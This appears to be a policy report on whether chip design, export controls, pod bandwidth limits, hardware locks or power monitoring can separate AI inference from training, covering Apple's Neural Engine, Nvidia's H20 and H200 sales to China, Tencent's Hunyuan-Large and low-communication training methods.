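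The penalty from fixed weights fell from 5.6 to 1.6 and then to nothing, with no change to the chip. That would not have been possible if the weights had been printed into metal, as they are in Taalas's chips. So when a maker describes a chip as having "fixed weights", the phrase can refer to the circuits or only to how the maker's software packages a model.

The faster run also produced a much worse model, which the headline figure of 22 minutes does not reflect. A model that guessed evenly among its 32,000 possible tokens would have a loss of about 10.4. Both runs started at 12.3, worse than even guessing. The slow run reached 6.2, equivalent to choosing among about 500 equally likely tokens. The fast run finished at 8.9 or 9.6 (the paper gives both), equivalent to choosing among 7,000 to 15,000. Kumaresan attributes the difference to the order in which the two runs read their training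 text, but that would be a surprisingly large effect. Until someone repeats the fast run with the slow run's order, it is safe to conclude only that the steps became faster.

Neither model could write anything useful after 1,000 steps. Kumaresan acknowledges this and presents the result as proof that training is stable. An earlier project by other programmers had broken down at the second step whenever it resumed from a saved model.

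### Gradients that vanish or overflow

Number formats also caused trouble. The engine multiplies in the usual 16-bit format, which has a narrower range than bfloat16. The smallest positive number this format can hold is about 0.00000006, and smaller gradients tend to become zero. *ANE Training* handles this with a simple, standard technique called loss scaling. The program multiplies the error by a large constant before the backward pass, which makes every gradient larger by the same factor, and then removes the factor before it updates the weights. With 12 layers the constant is 3,072, so a gradient of 0.00000001 becomes about 0.00003 instead of zero.

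Too large a constant makes numbers overflow instead. The format's upper limit is 65,504, but on the M1 and M2 one step in calculating a convolution's weight gradient overflows at about 4,094. In one of Bryngelson's tests, the gradients were correct with a constant of 384, but one became infinite at 512 and eight did at 1,024. Numbers in the forward pass normally stay well below the limit, so this low overflow point hinders training much more than inference.

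This problem is accidental, but it is the closest thing in either company's chips to a circuit that blocks training. A program can avoid it by choosing a smaller constant. It did not affect the digit-recognising network, because that network's only convolution was in the first layer, where the vulnerable step handles images rather than gradients. Apple's later chips use a different method and do not have the problem.

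### From one computer to a frontier run

All the Apple results come from single computers and small models. The 1,000 steps in Kumaresan's run took about 5.6 × 10^14 operations. MIRI's draft agreement would begin monitoring at 10^22 operations, about 18 million times as many. The engine did 0.66 trillion operations a second while computing, or 3.5% of its measured top speed of about 19 trillion. It averaged about 0.41 trillion, or 2%, including the time spent replacing weights.

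By a rough estimate, matching an H100's training speed with M4 Macs would cost nearly 8 times as much as buying the H100, before accounting for the slow connections between the Macs. The M4's engine trains at around 1 trillion operations a second, which is 5 to 9% of its top speed. An H100 at 40% of its top speed does about 400 trillion, so matching it would take around 400 Macs. At about 600 dollars each, the launch price of Apple's cheapest M4 Mac, they would cost 240,000 dollars, compared with about 31,000 dollars for an H100 in 2025.

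Most of that factor of 8 comes from the low efficiency. If better software raised the efficiency to 40%, about 55 Macs would be enough, at about the same cost as the H100. Nobody has come near 40% on this engine with a language model, and it may not be possible. But other parts of the delay disappeared so quickly that a government could not treat the factor of 8 as a property of the hardware.

The connections between machines are a longer-lasting obstacle. An M4 Mac with 16 GB of memory cannot hold the training state of even a 1-billion-weight model, which alone takes 16 GB, so a frontier model would have to be split across thousands of machines. None of the Apple projects tried to train on more than one machine.

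Apple's engine is also slow at running language models, so its low training speed doesn't show that Apple had found a good way to separate training from inference. In Kumaresan's tests, the engine generated 170 tokens a second with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, while the CPU in the same computer generated 283. Bryngelson found that the GPU was 2.7 times as fast as the engine at generating text for 16 users at once. The engine does best on image recognition, where one common operation ran 3.8 times as fast as on the GPU.

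For policy, the effort required may matter more than the speeds. Apple publishes almost nothing about how the engine works, which used to be a real barrier. The maderix project overcame much of that barrier as a weekend hobby, with the AI model Claude helping to write the code. This weakens Scher and Thiergart's hope that chips unintentionally bad at training could at least restrain domestic developers.

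Apple can still block the methods these projects use, and Bryngelson notes that they break when the operating system changes. This would inconvenience a company that wanted to sell a product based on them, but it would not stop an owner willing to leave a few thousand machines without updates.

Kumaresan suspects that phone chips from Qualcomm, Samsung and Google have similar restrictions, with weights built into the program and undocumented limits. If so, similar methods may work on them. But the conclusion does not necessarily apply to every specialised chip. Inferentia2 and the Neural Engine both let the user change the weights and arrange matrix multiplications in almost any order, which is most of what a backward pass needs. The chips from Groq, Etched and Taalas have limits built into the silicon, so they are a much better test of whether hardware can allow inference but prevent training.

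## What did the sale of Nvidia's H20 to China show?

Nvidia designed the H20 for China in 2023, after American export rules barred its better chips. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but more memory and equally fast links to other chips. It is the largest trial so far of separating training from inference by giving a chip plenty of memory bandwidth but little arithmetic speed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports in *The H20 Problem* (2025) that Nvidia made at least a million H20s in a year. Going by its specifications, the chip generates text slightly faster than an H100, while training on it costs perhaps two or three times as much.

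### How the export rules measured a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Its first limits on AI chips, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it passed both a threshold for arithmetic speed and one for the speed of its links to other chips (600 GB a second). Nvidia then made the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had links of 400 GB a second instead of 900. Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months in 2023. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months.

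In October 2023 BIS dropped the threshold for links and relied on two measures of arithmetic performance. The first is total processing performance (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP.

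The second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could split one large chip into four small ones, each below the TPP limit, and leave the buyer to wire them together. Each small chip would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same.

For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 thresholds were:

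| Requirement | Chips covered |
|---|---|
| Licence, which BIS would normally refuse | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 |
| Advance notice to BIS, which could then object | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. Its TPP was 1.3% below the threshold for notice and its density about 9% below, so Nvidia could sell it freely. Neither measure included memory. From December 2024 the rules restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own but, as the Institute for Progress points out, not the same memory once a maker had attached it to a chip.

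### The H20 beside the H100

These are Nvidia's specifications, with the H100 in its standard data-centre version. Nvidia often advertises arithmetic speeds twice as high for the H100, but those speeds apply only when half the weights are zero in a regular pattern.

| | H20 | H100 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 148 | 989 | 15% |
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
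| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 44 | 67 | 66% |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 119% |
| Links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |
| Power | 400 W | 700 W | 57% |

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), an influential paper on how Chinese companies cope with the controls, says that the H20 has "three-quarters of the performance" of the H100. It does not specify the kind of performance, and no line of the table matches that figure. The closest is ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which makes up little of the computation in training a language model. Most of that computation is matrix products, for which the H20 has 15% of the H100's performance. The paper therefore makes the H20 look about five times as good for training as it is.

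The Institute for Progress says that the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The figure comes from an analysis that SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, before Nvidia began deliveries, so it was a projection, not a test result. The H20's memory bandwidth is higher than the H100's by almost exactly the same proportion. Bandwidth is a fair guide to speed during decode, the stage when the chip generates text and mostly waits for data from memory.

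The H20's advantage over the H100 depends on how many users share each reading of the weights. With 8-bit weights, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at about 40 users, and beyond about 44 the H100 is faster. (This ignores the KV cache, which favours the H20 because reading it takes a lot of bandwidth and little arithmetic.) But a chip may not have enough memory to serve that many users. If one chip holds Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, an H20 has room for 20 conversations of 4,000 tokens and an H100 has room for 7. With those numbers of conversations, the H20 would produce roughly 830 tokens a second in total and the H100 about 300. The gap would shrink if the operator spread the model over several chips.

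In prefill, however, when the chip processes the user's input, the H20 is much slower than the H100. Processing a 10,000-token document with this model takes 1.4 × 10^15 operations. At half its top speed, an H100 needs about 1.4 seconds and an H20 about 9.5.

For training, it takes 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. But the H20 was much cheaper, at about 12,000 dollars compared with about 31,000, so equal training speed costs about 2.6 times as much in chips. It also takes nearly four times as much electricity. The true cost could be lower, because the H20's large memory and fast links should let it work closer to its top speed. If it reached 60% of its top speed and an H100 reached 40%, the chips would cost 1.7 times as much. Extra servers and buildings would raise the cost again. If training cost 2.6 times as much, better algorithms would make up the difference in about ten months.

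A designer could try to raise the penalty by removing more arithmetic capacity. A chip with a tenth of the H20's arithmetic capacity, the same memory and the same price would have a penalty of about 26, but it would take a minute and a half to read the 10,000-token document. Arithmetic would also limit the chip's speed with only four users sharing each reading of the weights. Serving would become more expensive well before training became impractical for a state.

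### Did Tencent train Hunyuan-Large on H20s?

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, released a model called Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. Several American documents cite it as proof that a Chinese company trained a leading model on H20s. The evidence shows that Tencent fine-tuned the model on H20s, but not which chips it used for pre-training.

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model is a mixture of experts with 389 billion weights, of which each token uses 52 billion. Its technical report, *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), describes the training data and method in detail but does not name the training chip. According to the report, the model learned from 7 trillion tokens, and training took about 9.59 operations per active weight per token, more than the usual 6 because of attention over long texts and the routing between experts. Multiplying the tokens, active weights and operations per weight gives about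 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 needed.

The claim about H20s goes back to the README, the page of instructions that Tencent published with the model's code. Gupta and colleagues write that it "explicitly states" that Tencent trained the model on H20s. A copy from November 2024, kept by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, is narrower. Under the heading for training, Tencent says that it tested the code on H20s and that full fine-tuning takes at least 32 of them, or 8 for a low-rank adapter. These are the requirements for adapting a finished model. On the same page, Tencent says that running the model takes 16 GPUs, either H800s or H20s, so it evidently had other chips in mind too.

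The fine-tuning result still shows that chips can fine-tune a model without holding all of its training state in their own memory. At 16 bytes per weight, this model's training state takes up about 6,200 GB, and 32 H20s hold only about 3,100 GB, so Tencent's settings moved part of the state into the servers' ordinary memory.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for traces of the hardware in the training code. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format (bfloat16) that Nvidia's GPUs have supported since 2020, and a way of moving data directly between GPUs that Nvidia allows only on its data-centre models. Several chips fit that description, including the A100, H100, H800 and H20, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code alone can't show which one Tencent used. Tencent had used A100s for an earlier image model. The published scripts are also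 for fine-tuning, so they may differ from those Tencent used for pre-training.

The Institute for Progress argues that Tencent probably broke a separate American rule, which forbids using even freely sold chips in a Chinese "supercomputer". The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can do 200 million billion single-precision (32-bit) operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute calculates that about 2,700 H20s would reach this limit, and that a smaller cluster would have needed four to nine months to train Hunyuan-Large. It concludes that Tencent probably used a larger cluster, because DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in under two months.

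That estimate has several weak points. The figure of 2,700 chips is based on the H20's speed in TF32, an Nvidia format that stores only 19 bits of each number. With true 32-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 4,550 chips. A footnote in the same document gives a training time of 67 to 151 days instead of four to nine months, and these times fit the larger number of chips. The 151-day figure assumes that the chips work at 40% of their top speed, which is realistic. Tencent could therefore have trained the model legally in about five months. Nobody outside the company knows how long the training took, and DeepSeek's schedule is weak evidence of Tencent's.

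In a July 2025 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, told the Commerce Secretary that Tencent "reportedly" used H20s to train the model and "almost certainly" exceeded the supercomputer limit, which he put at about 4,550 chips. The letter gives the claim political weight but adds no evidence, because its source is the Institute's paper, which relies on the README and an outside analysis of it.

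| Source | What it establishes | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's README | Tencent tested fine-tuning on H20s | Firm |
| Gupta and colleagues, from the code | The scripts are for Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2020 or later | Fairly firm, but does not single out the H20 |
| Gupta and colleagues, from the README | Tencent pre-trained the model on H20s | Weak, since the README only discusses fine-tuning |
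| Institute for Progress | Tencent probably used more than 2,700 H20s | Weak, since it assumes both the chip and the duration |
| House Select Committee | The same, with a limit of 4,550 | Not independent |

The H20's specifications leave little doubt that Tencent could have trained the model on these chips, which matters more than whether it did. At 40% of top speed, about 11,400 H20s would do 3.5 × 10^24 operations in two months. That many chips is about 1% of a year's production and would have cost roughly 140 million dollars. The H20 is an ordinary Nvidia GPU that runs ordinary training software, so engineers would not have needed workarounds like those programmers devised for Apple's Neural Engine.

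### From free sale to a ban, and then to better chips

By early 2025 Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips. The Institute for Progress called this more than six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI cluster, which had 200,000 GPUs. That is correct by chip count, but the order had only about as much computing power for training as Colossus, because 1.3 million H20s can do about as much arithmetic as 200,000 H100s. For generating text, the order may have been equivalent to 1.6 million H100s.

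In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. For the first time, a chip's ability to serve models was enough to restrict it. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which is a concern about large clusters more than about inference.

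The halt lasted three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In July the administration assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then blocked purchases of the H20.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the government taking 25%. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, with 141 GB of memory and bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second. It trains models 6.7 times as fast as the H20 and should generate text about 20% faster. With that decision, the United States stopped trying to sell China a chip that was good for inference but poor for training.

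BIS put the new policy into a rule in January 2026. It considers licences for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second (DRAM is the main memory attached to a chip, as opposed to the small fast memory inside it). For chips above either limit, BIS still presumes that it will refuse. The exporter has to meet further conditions:

- the chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from them
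- the total TPP shipped to China is no more than half of what American customers have received of the same product
- an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before they leave
- the buyer has procedures to keep out military and other forbidden users

The Institute for Progress had asked BIS to count memory bandwidth in order to stop the H20. The rule does count it, but the new limit is more than 60% above the H20's bandwidth. Google's serving chip, the TPU 8i, would exceed both limits.

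### How things stand in late 2026

China has bought few chips under the new rule. Chinese officials did not tell companies that they would permit some imports of the H200 until around August 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story from November, reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H100's generation in its third quarter. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, and its forecasts include no further sales.

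Other routes are narrowing too. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia now limits how much of its partners' overseas cloud capacity can go to Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips has risen to 2.8 million dollars. On December 3 senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled to China and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Smuggling limits what any inference chip can achieve in export policy, because a buyer who can get training chips illegally does not have to train on legal inference chips.

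In August 2026 The Information, a technology news site, cited two Nvidia employees who said that the company would begin shipping Groq 3 chips, which are more specialised than the H20, to China in small batches by the end of the year. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that this was wrong, and that it had no sales of these chips in China "today" and no version for China in its plans. *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, the Tom's Hardware article, notes that this denial is narrower than the one Huang gave in March, when he called a similar report "totally false". The Information's sources had described the silicon as unchanged, so Nvidia's statement that it plans no special Chinese version does not quite exclude sales of the standard one.

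If such sales did go ahead, they would be a test with a chip much closer to inference-only than the H20. The Groq 3 is meant to handle decode alongside Nvidia's newest GPUs, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. The Information's sources said that Nvidia had rewritten the software so that the chip could work with processors available there, and that the chip already fell within American export limits. The new bandwidth limit is a poor fit for chips of this type because it counts only DRAM, and Groq relies on SRAM. The Institute's other proposal, to restrict any data-centre chip with high-bandwidth memory attached, would not cover the Groq 3 for the same reason.

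### Should a country sell inference chips to a rival?

Supporters' first argument for sales is about money and market share. Huang argues in his written testimony (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*) that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". The usual version of this argument is that each Nvidia chip sold in China is one that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, does not sell, that Chinese programmers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia can spend the revenue on research.

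Licensed sales to China were only about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter. The Institute for Progress says that manufacturing capacity, rather than demand, limited Nvidia's sales in 2025. Making one less chip for China would have freed capacity for one that an American company wanted.

The argument about Huawei is stronger in principle, but it depends on Huawei having chips it cannot sell. Moolenaar's letter cites an official estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. The Institute expected Chinese demand to far exceed Huawei's supply for years, mainly because Huawei could not get enough advanced silicon and memory. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, American sales mostly add to China's computing power and take few sales from Huawei. American sales might still lower Huawei's prices, and they would matter more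 once its factories caught up with demand. Beijing can also protect Huawei by refusing the imports, as it did with the H20.

Opponents say the chips would help China build better models, not just use them. Inference chips can produce training data and run the attempts that reinforcement learning needs, and Moolenaar's committee says H20s directly enabled DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. In his letter, Moolenaar also warns that Chinese companies could give away models developed on American chips and so set the world standard. He proposes a moving limit, set slightly above the best chip China can make in quantity. This would give Chinese buyers a reason to choose the American chip while adding little to what each chip can do, but it would not limit how many they buy.

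Substitution would remain a problem even if the chip truly could not train, though some of the other objections would disappear. A company that serves its customers on general-purpose chips can buy inference chips for that work and move the old ones to training. Huang estimated in 2024 that about 40% of the use of Nvidia's chips was inference. A Chinese company with the same split could move that 40% to training, which would increase its training capacity by two-thirds. An exporter would therefore have to consider the buyer's whole stock of chips, and the effect would be largest for a buyer that uses many general-purpose chips for serving.

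## Could limits on cabling, locks or monitoring do what chip design cannot?

A new chip design would not change the chips already in use. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Governments could instead restrict the cables between those chips, lock the chips so that they run only permitted work, or monitor what their owners do with them. Slow cables come closest to creating an inference-only machine, because the text used in inference takes up far less data than the gradients used in training.

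### Pods with fast links inside and slow links outside

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed in 2024 that makers sell AI chips in "fixed sets". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the maker would group the chips into a pod. Each chip could exchange data at full speed with the others in its pod, but the pod's connection to the outside would be too slow for a large training run across many pods. The chips would check for unauthorised changes and shut down if they found any. A looser version would give every chip a cryptographic identity and let a regulator raise or lower the number of chips that may connect. The paper leaves open how an operator could replace broken chips in a fixed set without also being able to add extra ones.

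Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in data centres. They would put network equipment around each pod of, say, 128 chips, with a physical switch that allows either the usual 400 gigabits a second or only about 1 megabit. Inspectors would confirm the wiring and the switch's position through visits and cameras, without needing to see the operator's code, weights or data.

Training Llama 3 70B produces 140 GB of gradients per step, which would take 13 days to send over a connection of 1 megabit per second. At that rate, a run of 3.75 million steps would last more than 130,000 years. The same connection could carry nearly 59,000 tokens a second in each direction, because a token takes up only about 17 bits.

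Scher and Thiergart derived the limit of 1 Mb a second from Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB a second. Serving the same model takes about 85 KB of text a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. They then assumed that better methods could make each exchange of gradients 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which would cut the requirement to 13 MB a second. Their limit, equal to 125 KB a second, is about 100 times lower than that but still leaves room for the text.

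The limit also blocks the usual workaround for Ethernet-speed links, which is to split the model's layers between groups of chips and send only activations from one group to the next. The activations take up 16 KB per token, so a connection of 1 Mb a second could carry them for fewer than 8 tokens a second. Scher and Thiergart calculate that even with a narrower model and activations compressed 100-fold, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Meta's did.

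Scher and Thiergart acknowledge several drawbacks. Loading the 405-billion-weight model at 1 Mb a second would take 75 days, so the switch would have to open the fast connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to control what passes through. Pictures and video are a bigger problem. A one-megabyte image would occupy a whole pod's connection for 8 seconds, and the pod could not stream even one ordinary high-definition video. They suggest keeping most pods to text and watching the others more closely, or limiting only the data that leaves a pod, so that models could still read images but not produce them. Pods of 128 chips may also be too small for the most efficient serving, since Google builds pods of up to 1,152 chips for its TPU 8i.

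Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of all this as "high", with less than two years of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious. It classes limits on outside network equipment as near-term but limits built into the chips as speculative, because no such chips exist. It also warns that progress in distributed training may make both less useful.

### Training that communicates rarely

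Much of that progress builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind (*DiLoCo*, 2023). Each group of chips gets its own copy of the model and trains it on different text for up to several hundred steps. The groups then exchange their weight changes, average them, and continue from the same updated model. Suppose a weight begins at 1.0 and two groups move it to 1.4 and 1.2. The average change is 0.3, so simple averaging gives 1.3. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds.

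On a model with only about 150 million weights, DiLoCo with eight groups performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Scher and Thiergart report that when another team tried the method on a model with 1.1 billion weights, the results were slightly worse than ordinary training when the groups exchanged updates every 125 steps, and worse again when they did so every 500.

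Adding groups also reduces the model's quality. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one group to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the training computation. If the trend continued, a run split between 100 groups would need about 2.5 times the computation of an ordinary run to reach the same quality, and one split between 10,000 would need 6 times.

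Other methods shrink each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) sends different parts of the model at different times, while training continues, and cuts each number it sends to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates the total bandwidth saving at about 100-fold.

The table applies the 1 Mb limit to a model with 70 billion weights, trained on pods of 128 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. Each pod processes a million tokens per step, which takes about 8 seconds. The slowdown calculation assumes that the pods keep training while they send data, so the slower activity determines the total time.

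| How the pods share what they learn | Data per exchange | Time to send it | Training time between exchanges | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per weight | 140 GB | 13 days | 8 seconds | about 140,000 times |
| Every 100 steps, 8 bits | 70 GB | 6.5 days | 14 minutes | about 700 times |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 35 GB | 3.2 days | 68 minutes | about 70 times |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 100-fold | 1.4 GB | 3.1 hours | 68 minutes | about 2.7 times |

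The table's last row should worry anyone who wants to rely on the limit, although nobody has shown that its result is achievable. The 500 steps come from a very small model, and the 100-fold compression comes from a fine-tuning experiment. Including the loss of quality from 100 pods would raise the penalty from 2.7 to nearly 7. That is still far below the 100 that Scher and Thiergart were aiming for, mainly because they assumed exchanges about every 10 minutes, while the last row has one every 68 minutes.

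Regulators could respond by lowering the limit. Scher and Thiergart expect operators could compress text to less than one bit per token, which seems optimistic. Even at 4 bits per token, a pod could serve text through a connection a quarter as fast, which would raise the last slowdown from 2.7 to about 11. Regulators therefore have some room to lower the limit, though less than the original factor of 1.5 million suggests.

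A much looser limit would be useless. The US Commerce Department once asked for comments on a limit of 1 GB a second outside a pod, 8,000 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart propose. Even if a whole pod had to share that connection, it could send the 70 GB in the second row in just over a minute, while it trained for 14 minutes.

### The largest models trained over the internet

Companies have tested these methods on real models, using chips scattered around the world. Contributors to INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, trained it on a trillion tokens and exchanged 8-bit numbers once every 100 steps. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a training run that anyone could join, for a model with 72 billion weights. According to the model card, more than 20 participants trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens.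 That comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly half the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft agreement.

Training a model with 100 billion weights over the internet is at an earlier stage. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that single GPUs in different places, each holding part of the model, trained it at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. If that speed held for a whole run, training over the internet would take only about 1.5 times as long. But this was an early pre-training run, so it is better evidence about speed than about the quality of a finished model.

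Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs conducted over the internet up to the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the biggest models. The computation used in internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, and at those rates it would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will, because volunteers and small companies cannot gather enough chips. It does not expect bandwidth to be the obstacle.

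That is of little help to an international agreement, because a state that owns thousands of pods already has the chips. The pods' connections would hold it back, because they are much slower than ordinary internet connections. A typical home connection can upload about 60 Mb a second, whereas all 128 chips in a pod would share 1 Mb a second.

### What a single pod could train

Limits on outside links also cannot stop a pod from training a model by itself. At 40% of top speed, a pod of 128 H100s does about 5 × 10^16 operations a second, or 4 × 10^23 in three months. That is enough to train a model with about 58 billion weights, using the common rule of 20 training tokens per weight. The pod would pass the draft agreement's limit on post-training, 10^23 operations, in a little over three weeks, and its limit on training runs, 10^24, in about seven and a half months.

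A current training run gives a check on these figures. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a mixture of experts with 535 billion weights, of which each token uses 23 billion. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run would take about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, using 11 racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips for about three months. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave December 1 as the expected end of pre-training. At the same speed per chip, one pod of 128 GB200s would need about 19 months to do the same training. That is nearly as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's training used, and all the gradients would stay within the pod.

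One pod of H100s would take almost 400 years to train the largest frontier model of 2025, if that model took around 6 × 10^26 operations, as Epoch AI's comparison implies. But the limit on pod size would have to fall as chips and algorithms improved, and every reduction would make large models less efficient to serve. The limit would also do little to slow reinforcement learning, where most of the work can be rollouts that need little communication.

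### Locks on what a chip can run

A government could instead require a lock that lets a chip run only what is on an approved list. A list of models is more promising than a list of operations, since training and inference mostly use the same operations. Before running a model, the chip would calculate a short fingerprint of the model's weights, called a hash, and check that a regulator had signed it. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so after a single training step the chip would not run the model without a new signature.

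This would give an ordinary accelerator something like the permanent weights of Taalas's chips, except that the regulator could approve a replacement. The list would have to cover programs as well as models, because a general-purpose chip stores weights and activations in the same memory. Owners would need a signature for every update and adapter. That might be tolerable for a hospital that changes its model twice a year, but a cloud company with thousands of customers, each with their own adapter, would need a very fast approval system.

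Another kind of lock is a licence that runs out. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which a regulator issues a cryptographic key for a set amount of computation, after which the owner needs a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND scheme in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. It also describes a sturdier design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each able to stop the circuits around it. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up 0.5% of an H100.

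A licence of this kind only counts operations, so it does not distinguish training from inference. A buyer licensed for three months' worth of serving could use the same computation for three months of training. The licence does give the regulator leverage, because the regulator can refuse to renew it until inspectors have visited. For exported chips, this would solve the problem that the seller never sees them again.

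But the buyer would be giving a foreign power the ability to switch off its AI services. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will find this unacceptable. One proposed remedy is to require approval from a majority of a group of governments, though nobody has worked out the details.

The most ambitious lock is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding it to AI accelerators. A secure processor would sit beside the accelerator and check the instructions and data going in and out. It could count operations, compare the chip's memory with the work the owner had declared, or decide which other chips the accelerator may connect to. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both and erase the secret keys or permanently disable the chip if someone broke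 in.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets two requirements. It must be infeasible to bypass the check and keep the device working, even with sophisticated physical tampering. Governments must also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Regulators could then respond to a new training method by sending out a new rule, which they could not do with an inference-only chip.

Estimates of readiness vary with how much security they assume:

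- A basic licensing system might reach existing chips as a firmware update within about a year, but it would be vulnerable to physical attack.
- Scher and Thiergart think that one version of FlexHEG could be ready in less than two years, including testing, and that operators could then add it to existing chips.
- Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early ones may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years.
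- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and a further 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

The shorter estimates are for locks that would probably hold against a company, and the longer ones are for locks meant to withstand a state. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, says commercial products already use hardware licences, but the technology must be made more secure before anyone relies on it against an adversary. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends making such mechanisms a condition of export, with later deadlines for those that need years of research.

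Commercial locks have a discouraging record. In 2021 Nvidia began selling consumer graphics cards that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed it down, while leaving games at full speed. By the middle of 2022 outsiders had undone the restriction in software. Like an inference-only lock, it had to recognise one kind of computation and restrict it on a chip physically able to do it. However, Nvidia had not built it to keep out a government, and a secure processor in a sealed enclosure would be much harder to defeat.

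### Telling training from inference by power and data traffic

Inspectors could also leave the chips unrestricted and try to work out from outside what they are being used for. A large training run usually keeps many chips at a steady, high load and sends data between them in a regular pattern. When chips serve a model to users, the load tends to rise and fall with the number of users, and the messages between chips are smaller. A classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) can learn these differences from records of power use, network traffic and chip activity.

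*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have distinguished AI training from other computing activity in general with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. This result is less relevant here because distinguishing between training a language model and serving one is a narrower problem, and probably a harder one.

Even 95% accuracy would leave inspectors with a lot of work. Suppose a country runs 10,000 large jobs in a year, 5 of which are secret training runs, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of each kind. It would probably catch at least 4 of the 5, but it would also wrongly flag about 500 others. Inspectors would need another way to check each flagged job. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for classifiers that rely on power use alone.

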